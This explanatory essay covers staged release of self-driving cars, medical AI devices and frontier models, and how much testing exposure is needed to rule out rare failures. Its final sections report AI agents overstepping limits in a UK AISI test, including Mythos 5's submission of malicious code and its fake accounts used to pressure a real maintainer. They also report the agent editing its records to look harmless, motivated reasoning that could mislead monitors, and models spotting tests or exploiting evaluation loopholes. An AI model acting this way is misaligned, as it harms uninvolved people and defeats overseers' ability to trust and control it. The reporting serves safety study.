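# What keeping an AI system in research status protects against: staged release in driving, medicine and frontier models

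## What research status means in driving, medicine and frontier AI

Developers rarely release an AI system straight from the laboratory to the general public. A company that builds self-driving cars first runs them with a trained person behind the wheel. A hospital may run a diagnostic model for months before any doctor sees its output, and a company that trains large language models often gives a new one to chosen testers before opening access to everyone. A system has *research status* while someone runs it or offers it as a test, under restrictions that would not apply to a finished product. A *stage* is one step between the laboratory and general use, with restrictions on what the system may do, where, for whom and under whose supervision. *Wide deployment* follows the last stage and means that anyone who wants the system can use it under ordinary conditions.

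Holding a system back makes it safer in one sense, because fewer people are exposed to it. The developer may also learn from the delay what will go wrong later, but that depends on the restriction, the kind of failure and the field, since driving, medicine and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day) have reached quite different stages.

### Driving: three permits

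California, the centre of American testing, issues three kinds of permit for self-driving vehicles. Under *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulations the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer starts with a drivered testing permit. Before getting one, it must test its cars under controlled conditions that imitate the roads it plans to use. On public roads, a *safety driver* sits in the driver's seat, watches the traffic and the automation, and must be able to take over at once. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not charge them.

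A driverless testing permit allows a car to operate with no one in the driver's seat. Staff elsewhere can send guidance to a car that can't handle a situation, and some may drive it remotely. The operation is still a test, and passengers don't pay for rides.

The third permit covers deployment, which California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as operation on public roads outside a testing programme. To get it, a manufacturer must have logged a minimum test mileage and must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also name the vehicle's *operational domain*, the set of conditions for which a system has approval, and certify that the vehicle cannot, by design, drive itself outside that domain. These conditions include certain roads, speeds, weather and hours for a car, and would include certain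 patients and kinds of scan for a medical device.

Few companies in California have moved beyond testing with a driver. A background paper for legislators, California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), counts thirty-six companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that have received a permit to test without one, and three that have received a permit to deploy cars with no human driver. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permits to deploy and to test without a driver. The state has required manufacturers to take these steps in order only since April 2026.

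A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether companies may charge passengers. Pilot services must be free. Paid services have separate requirements for rides with and without a safety driver, so the presence of a safety driver does not by itself make a ride a test. When a company expands its operational domain, the commission's staff must also approve a revised passenger safety plan. For example, the DMV approved new areas and a new vehicle for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in November 2025, and the commission's staff approved the revised plan in August 2026 (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*).

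Deployment as California defines it therefore does not mean wide deployment. According to California State Assembly figures, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state by September 2025, but its cars still could not go everywhere customers might want.

### Medicine: stages that a developer can skip

The American stages for medical devices are older, and the central regulation dates from 1980. In the first stage, a product is for research only. A laboratory test at this stage may go on the market if its label reads "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures", according to RAPS (2013), a society of regulatory professionals. In the equivalent stage, an AI model usually runs on stored records of past patients.

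A *silent trial* may follow, in which the model runs on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees or acts on its output. Engineers in driving and software call this shadow mode. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) explain in *The silent trial* that their Toronto hospital uses it as the second of three phases, after development on past data and before a clinical evaluation in which the model influences care.

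For that last phase, a developer in the United States normally needs an investigational device exemption (IDE). The exemption lets the developer lawfully ship an unapproved device for a study by replacing rules that bind marketed products with other rules. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *IDE Approval Process*, a study that could cause serious harm needs approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board, the committee that reviews the ethics of research at a hospital. A lower-risk study needs only the board's approval. Either way, subjects normally have to give informed consent.

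The regulation, eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, requires a label stating that the law limits the device to investigational use. The sponsor may not promote the device, describe it as safe or effective for the purpose under study, charge more than its costs, or prolong the study unduly. Certain noninvasive diagnostic products are exempt from nearly all of these rules, as long as nobody relies on their diagnoses without confirming them by an established method. A silent trial would seem to meet that condition easily, since nobody relies on its output.

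Market clearance is the last stage. Most AI devices reach American hospitals through a route called 510(k), which requires a developer to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023, 668 of which took this route. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that 510(k) does not require prospective testing on people. A developer can therefore go from testing a device on stored data to selling it without a silent trial or a clinical trial.

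Many appear to have done so. Of the 691 devices, 368 came with some report of a study, and in six cases the study was a randomised trial. Developers may have run trials that they did not report, so the true number could be higher. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives a more recent count that is no more encouraging. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* raises a possible remedy, which is to add a stage of controlled market introduction with closer monitoring after clearance if devices from the faster routes turn out to cause more trouble once on sale.

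### Frontier models: stages by company policy

Companies that train frontier models also release them in a rough sequence. Staff first use a new model for daily work and tests. Outside testers try it next, including government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and specialists who try to provoke harmful output. In a *limited preview*, selected customers or researchers get access before general release, or instead of it. General release opens the model to anyone with an account. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone with suitable hardware can run it. If something goes wrong, a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall weights that others have copied.

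A company can shorten this sequence or leave steps out, and for the most part no regulator controls the move from one stage to the next. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models. They found that most such risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. Release does have some legal weight in the EU, whose AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

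AI developers use the label "research preview" voluntarily. OpenAI applied it to ChatGPT in November 2022, when it let anyone sign up for the chatbot. Users could read the label as a warning to expect mistakes, but it did not restrict who could use ChatGPT or what they could ask. A developer who offered a medical device labeled investigational to the general public would be breaking federal rules, which allow only qualified investigators to receive one.

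California forbids companies from charging fares while they test self-driving cars, and US law limits the price of an investigational medical device to what the developer needs to recover its costs. Both rules give developers a reason to finish testing, because they can't make a profit until they do. By contrast, a company that releases an AI model as a preview can charge whatever it likes and keep the "preview" label for as long as it wants.

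### Limiting a failure and revealing it

A stage of release can limit how many people a failure reaches, and it can reveal the failure so that the developer can correct it before it affects more people. A good test does both, but the two aims conflict. How much a developer can observe depends on *exposure*, the amount of use in which failures can be seen, whether measured in miles, patients, conversations or tasks. A restriction that reduces exposure therefore reduces both the harm and the evidence.

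In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority complained that driverless cars kept stopping in traffic lanes, for anything from minutes to hours. It thought the reported stops were a fraction of the real number, partly because most reports came from late at night, when few people were on the streets to notice. A car that stalls on an empty street holds up hardly anyone, but stalls there are harder to count and reveal little about what happens when a car blocks an ambulance.

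In August the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to extend its paid service to all hours. According to the California State Assembly, within days Cruise vehicles had obstructed emergency responders, frozen at intersections and been in a collision with a fire engine. The timing does not prove that the quieter hours had hidden these problems, because public attention to the cars had also grown. Still, the city's interpretation of its emergency calls suggests that at night the stalls had affected fewer people and been less noticeable.

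Companies also release some chatbots to everyone as research previews. Their faults will appear quickly, but the whole public will be exposed to them.

### Eight classes of failure

Whether a stage reveals a failure depends on what it takes for the failure to appear. Some failures appear within an afternoon, and others only after a great deal of use. Some will not appear however long the testing lasts, because the stage has removed whatever triggers them. Eight classes of failure are worth naming.

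*Frequent errors* can be found with only modest exposure. Cruise's cars braked hard without good cause often enough to lead to complaints and several rear-end collisions, and the company recalled the software to fix the problem. Almost any stage of release that involves real roads or real cases should be enough to catch these errors, if someone keeps count.

*Rare errors* take much more exposure, or bad luck, to detect. In October 2021, the software in a Pony.ai test car mistook a tiny, harmless rounding discrepancy for evidence that the car was not where it should be, and shut down. Within 2.5 seconds, the car hit a street sign. The regulator found out about the fault because of the crash. An equally rare fault in another small test fleet could easily have stayed hidden until the fleet was large.

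*Changed-conditions failures* appear when a system encounters places, people or inputs unlike those it was tested on, so more driving on the same streets does little to expose them. A model that Kwong and colleagues built to detect obstructed kidneys in infants scored 0.90 on past cases but 0.50 on new patients, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The drop was largely because the new images had a different file format. Finding such failures depends more on the variety of the test data than on the amount. The researchers had plenty of past scans, but all of them shared the property that hid the fault.

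*Failures of the people working with the system* are errors by the safety driver, the doctor or the user rather than by the software alone. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after its safety driver had been looking at a phone. A test may understate how badly ordinary users will handle the system, because test staff have training that those users lack. It may also overstate the risk of human error, because some of the jobs test staff do disappear later. A driverless car, for example, has no safety driver to become bored.

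*Misuse and attack* require somebody who wants the system to do harm or to fail. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise driverless cars by placing traffic cones on the hoods. This did not require an engineering mistake in the ordinary sense. A closed test with friendly participants will include few people who would try such things, unless the developer hires people to do so.

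*Common-cause failures* affect many copies of a system at once, through a single event or a shared flaw. When a power cut put out traffic signals across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo vehicles stopped on the roads. A fleet of cars stopped at dark junctions can obstruct a city, while a single one is only a nuisance. The harm therefore depends on how many copies are in use at the same time, and an early stage keeps that number small. These failures overlap with rare errors, because a fault like Pony.ai's, in software that thousands of cars share, could stop many of them on the same day.

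*Slow effects*, such as lost skill, over-reliance or emotional dependence, build up through long use. A doctor who for years lets software point out polyps during colonoscopies may become worse at finding them unaided. A one-month test would not show this, even with ten thousand patients. Detecting it requires following the same doctors over a long period and measuring how well they work without the software. Few tests last that long or study the user at all.

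*Test-specific behaviour* is behaviour that changes because a system or person knows or suspects that a test is under way. Bengio and colleagues report that frontier models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Similarly, a safety driver who knows that a camera is recording will probably watch the road more carefully than an owner driving the same car home from work. More testing does not help with this problem if every additional hour still looks like a test.

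## How much use a stage needs before its silence means anything

The longer a system is tested without failing, the stronger the evidence that it rarely fails. Statisticians quantify this with a shortcut called the *rule of three*. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n.

The rule comes from a short calculation. Let p be the chance of failure in any one trial. The chance of getting through one trial safely is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which so long a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

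(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The true rate may lie anywhere between zero and this bound, but it is easy to mistake the bound for an estimate. Under regulatory guidance, drug companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects first seen after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

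### Miles

In California, a light self-driving vehicle needs 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before its maker can apply to deploy it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each phase. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, also lists a reduced minimum of 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles and notes that no other state requires a fixed number of test miles for a permit.

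If a company's light vehicles finish one phase without seriously injuring anybody, the upper bound on their rate is 3 per 50,000 miles, or 60 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers have about 0.21 per million, according to Waymo's published benchmark for surface streets in the cities where it operates. The clean phase therefore does not rule out cars nearly 300 times as dangerous as human drivers. Cars 100 times as dangerous would still have about a one-in-three chance of finishing the phase without a serious injury. To bring the bound down to the human rate, the company would have to drive about 14 million miles without one.

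The 50,000-mile minimum is still useful for catching frequent errors. A fault that causes a crash every 10,000 miles on average has a better than 99% chance of causing at least one within 50,000 miles, provided no safety driver steps in first. A company has to support any claims about rarer errors with the safety case that the DMV also requires.

Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so a higher death rate takes far more driving to rule out. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, using the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

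| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to match it | Multiple of California's 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 16 |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 37 |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 290 |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 5,500 |

The rate for deaths is the national one that Kalra and Paddock used, and the other rates are Waymo's benchmarks.

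Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because few good fleets would drive that far without a death. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance of none. If one death occurs, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, and the required distance rises to roughly 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to prove an improvement if deaths did occur. If the cars were truly 20% safer than people, the fleet would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. For cars 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles.

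A regulator could insist on the miles anyway, but if the cars really are safer than human drivers, people will die in the meantime in crashes the cars would have avoided. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that cars released early may improve faster and save more people overall, but that public anger at a crash by an unready car could halt the industry. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle whether the cars were safe enough, and recommended pilot studies before widespread use.

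### Patients and conversations

The arithmetic is the same for a medical trial. If none of the 500 patients in a trial of a diagnostic tool is harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3/500, or one patient in 167. If hospitals then used the tool on a million people, the trial result would be consistent with harm to as many as 6,000 of them. The bound is looser for any subgroup. If 50 of the trial patients were children, the trial could not rule out a 6% rate of harm in children.

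A study of an inhaled painkiller, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, was designed to enrol 1,250 patients. If none developed liver trouble, the investigators could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. However, they expected around 16 of them to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added comparison groups of patients who did not get it. Diagnostic AI presents the same difficulty. Doctors miss some cancers with or without software, so a trial of any size will probably include missed cancers, and only a control group can show whether the software increased their number.

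Suppose selected users hold 100,000 conversations with a language model during a limited preview, and the model has a fault that appears in one conversation per million. The chance that the fault appears at least once in the preview is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or just under 10%. If the company then releases the model and people hold a billion conversations with it, the fault will appear about 1,000 times.

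The preview in this example will probably expose nobody to the fault, so it limits harm very well but reveals almost nothing about the fault. The company would need about 3 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Whether a test that large is worthwhile depends on how serious the fault is, since a thousand garbled recipes in a billion conversations would hardly matter, but a thousand sets of working instructions for a nerve agent would be a catastrophe.

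### What breaks the rule

These figures all depend on n counting only independent trials. Suppose 1,000 testers hold 100 conversations each, and the fault depends on something about the tester, such as the language they write in. Then all 100 of a tester's conversations are likely to fail or succeed together, and the test contains closer to 1,000 independent trials than 100,000. The Toronto kidney model is an extreme case, because all its past scans amounted to a single trial for the file-format fault. Cars that share software are not independent either.

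The system also has to stay the same. Developers usually repair a fault that a test reveals, and the repair may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in it from testing is to run the repaired software for a long time. Strictly, then, every update resets the count of failure-free use to zero. In practice, developers assume that most of what they learned about the old version holds for the new one, because starting over would discard nearly all their evidence. That assumption seems reasonable for a small patch to a car's software, but much less so when an AI company replaces one model with a more capable one.

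Test conditions also have to resemble later use. Late at night in San Francisco, Waymo's cars met 65% fewer pedestrians and 85% fewer cyclists than at other times, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*. For a fault that pedestrians trigger, 50,000 miles late at night are therefore perhaps as good a test as 17,500 miles at other times. This rough conversion is possible because someone counted the pedestrians. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody can make such conversions for software in general, because nobody knows how to measure how demanding one environment is compared with another.

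Somebody also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any trial that reports no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. The rule of three uses only the number of patients. San Francisco's complaint that late-night stalls went unreported concerns the first question, and no formula can correct afterwards for a search that wasn't thorough.

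### Getting more out of a short test

Developers have tried several ways to learn about rare failures without waiting for them, the most natural of which is to count more common events. California's new rules, for example, require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. If a car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles will produce about 50 events, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30% and to notice if it doubles.

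Injuries are hard to predict from near misses. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have about 18 injury crashes for each one that causes serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars have had about 60. Using the human ratio to predict Waymo's serious crashes from its injury crashes would therefore have given more than three times the actual number. The method overestimated the danger in this case, but it could underestimate it for another system. A car that brakes hard less often may be anticipating hazards better or failing to detect them.

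Simulation adds miles at less expense than road driving. By the time Waymo had driven a million miles with nobody behind the wheel, it had also driven tens of billions in simulation. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results tell us more about crashes that people have already had than about mistakes only a computer would make, since a simulation contains only what its builders put into it. For example, the rounding error that stopped Pony.ai's car would not appear in a simulator that gave the car its exact position.

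In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered aircraft, where the requirement may be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years, even with 10,000 copies running at once. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly, because these can be tested faster than real time. A system that gets one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could be tested to the same standard in 16 days. Language models have some of this advantage, because a developer can run many test conversations in parallel. But a person or another model has to judge every answer, and the conversations a developer invents may not resemble the ones users will have.

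Another approach is to track a program's improvement as engineers repair it, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over a handful of repairs. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because engineers find and fix the common faults first, and the rest take longer to find and matter less individually. In one control system they examined, testing for nearly twelve times as long made the program less than four times as reliable. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

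Littlewood and Strigini also treated the problem in Bayesian terms, which allow an assessor to combine a test with earlier evidence. In their formula, after a clean period t₀ the chance of getting through a further period t without failure is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where a and b describe what the assessor believed beforehand. An assessor who starts with no opinion sets a to 1 and b to 0. The chance is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. In other words, 50,000 clean miles justify even odds of another 50,000.

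An assessor who does have earlier evidence can give b a larger value. With a still at 1, b works like clean miles the car has already driven. This is a sensible way to give credit for simulation and engineering work, but the credit soon outweighs the test. If the assessor thinks that work is worth 14 million clean miles, then 50,000 miles on the road increase the total by less than half a percent, and the conclusion will be almost exactly what the assessor believed before the test.

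A good record with earlier products is only weak evidence that the next one will be safe. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no prior view of it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a laboratory that had released ten models without a disaster would have a one-in-twelve chance of a disaster with the eleventh. That is almost certainly too pessimistic for most kinds of disaster, because the assessor will know something about the model besides the company's record. But the formula also assumes that the eleventh model is like the first ten, which is optimistic if it can do dangerous things that they could not.

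For language models, a newer option is to measure how close each test came to failure. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that produced a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured it for many prompts and looked at how the highest values rose as the number of prompts grew.

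To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose that the worst 1% of prompts each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and that the worst 0.1% each have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The chance has gone from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method relies on the exponent shrinking by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. That gives a chance of about one in 460 for the worst 0.01% and one in 60 for the worst 0.001%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and saw no harmful answer could therefore forecast that a release with 100,000 prompts would probably include one with about a one-in-60 chance of producing a harmful answer.

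Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of comparisons, their estimate of the risk from the worst prompt was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

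This method improves on counting failures, but its forecasts rest on limited evidence. Each forecast depends on the ten worst prompts in the sample, so an unlucky sample can make it inaccurate. The researchers never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in use, whereas going from a preview of 100,000 conversations to a billion is a ten-thousandfold increase. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, while real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail.

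Research in 2026 has concentrated on estimating very small probabilities for a given prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making a deliberately unsafe copy of a model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and then scaling down the weight of each answer according to how much less likely the original was to produce it. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model with no harmful answers would support an upper bound of only 60 in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) develops a similar technique, motivated by one-in-a-billion failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling toward half-finished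 answers that seem likely to end in failure.

None of these techniques is dependable yet for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that existing estimators may return zero for such events or be systematically wrong. An estimate of zero is especially bad because it looks just like safety. Even with a perfect estimate for one prompt, the developer would still have to guess how often users will send that prompt or a worse one.

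### What Waymo's miles establish

Driving is the only one of the three fields where a company has collected enough exposure to test some of these claims directly. Waymo's first million miles without a driver included no reported injuries. By the rule of three, that put its rate of injury crashes below 3 per million miles, somewhat under Waymo's current human benchmark of 3.77. The bound for serious injuries was also 3 per million miles, but that is about 14 times the human rate, so the clean record was very weak evidence of safety from serious injuries.

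By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its figures imply three crashes that caused serious injury or death, or 0.01 per million miles, where human drivers on the same streets would have had about 58, or 0.21 per million. With three crashes instead of none, the rule uses 7.75 in place of 3 and gives an upper bound of about 0.03 per million, still only a seventh of the human rate. If the benchmark is roughly right, luck cannot explain the difference. Crashes with any reported injury and crashes in which an airbag deployed were each 82% less frequent than for human drivers.

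The evidence is less clear for single cities. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, where human drivers would have been expected to have about 1.2. Human drivers would also have had a 30% chance of having none, so this is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. By June the Atlanta total was 8.6 million miles, and the chance of human drivers having no such crash over that distance had fallen to about 15%. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have been expected to have about ten. The chance of human drivers having none there is less than one in 10,000.

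Waymo says it still has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. Its total has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure was for comparing a fleet that had no deaths with the national rate.

Waymo now drives about 4 million miles a week, so it covers in 16 months the distance that would have taken Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet 12.5 years. They were right that nobody could drive that far before release, and Waymo drove most of that distance afterwards, while carrying passengers.

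All of these comparisons depend on the human benchmark, which can be disputed on several grounds. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without that correction, its cars' injury rate would still be about 74% below the benchmark. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, and a careful driver in a new car is a tougher standard. To address the age of the cars, Waymo cites an insurance study that compared its cars with recent models and found 90% fewer injury claims. Nobody records how many miles sober people drive, so the comparison with careful drivers can't yet be made.

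A driverless car between fares has nobody inside to be hurt, which could lower the injury count. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by as much as injury crashes, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The figures leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare, and include hardly any driving in snow. They also pool every version of the software since the driverless service began, so a bad update last month would hardly show in a total of 271 million miles. Waymo says pooling is common practice in vehicle safety research, and it is right that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics.

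In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published an independent check, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. With 64 crashes, chance could move the 68% figure to between about 60% and 75%.

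For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The two differ more on minor crashes and individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS put Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 35% below the human rate, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. These figures cover different years and types of crash, so they do not contradict each other, but the 35% figure depends heavily on researchers' judgement about which scrapes a human driver would have reported. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for the city show 84% fewer injury crashes.

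The institute could calculate crash rates for Waymo because Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Cruise, Zoox and other companies had reported crashes to the federal government but not the miles driven, so nobody outside those companies could calculate their crash rates. A year without any crashes would have been equally hard to interpret. California's new rules require companies to report their mileage.

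## Keeping the test itself from harming outsiders

Testing a system before customers can use it can still expose other people to it. Uber's test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Language models posed less of this risk when they only produced text for a tester to read. Developers now also test them as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by running programs and using websites. An agent with an internet connection can affect people who don't know about the test.

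### A British test that reached a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran what it considered a routine test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They left the internet on so that the agents could download tools and have the same resources as a human attacker. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

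In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to real people, some of them containing harmful code. One agent posted public offers of collaboration, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

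The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The first of these actions took place on July 25. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked, and AISI noticed nothing until July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then ended every run within an hour.

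AISI gave several reasons for what happened. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed. Other agents acted outside the permitted limits even with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had thought this unnecessary for models with safety training. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as the models improved.

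The test was very good at revealing a failure but much worse at limiting it. AISI had never before seen a model target real people with social engineering. AISI points out that the public cannot buy these models with their filters off, which is reassuring about ordinary use. But because Mythos 5 was in research status, the maintainer had to deal with a more dangerous version than any customer could have used.

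### What the replays found

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation in October. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work up to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether the attack was within the rules.

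After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After sixteen, it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. The researchers acknowledge that the model might follow an instruction from the user more reliably than a line in a summary, but a prohibition that fails even 3% of the time is a poor substitute for closing the connection.

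Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming, on weak grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found instructions for an AI coding tool among the project's files and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such tools. Every justification that the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this motivated reasoning. It makes a model harder to supervise because a monitor that reads the reasoning may accept the excuse. Anthropic had concluded that its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

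Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in these replays. AISI suspects this is partly because Opus 5.5 more often recognised that it might be in a test, while Anthropic gives more credit to better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

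Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and calls the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". It also notes that AISI's tests no longer have open internet access as standard. Both organisations were investigating the model's conduct, but fixing the test was more urgent, because a safety test can't rely on the model being safe. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI accepts that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

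The incident also left AISI less able to test models. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1, from British testing before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time in a full simulation. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models and that no outsider was exposed. Simulation is the obvious way to protect outsiders, but it reveals less about a model that can tell it is in a simulation.

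### Closed tests that were open

AISI had connected its agents to the internet deliberately, but other testers did so without knowing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

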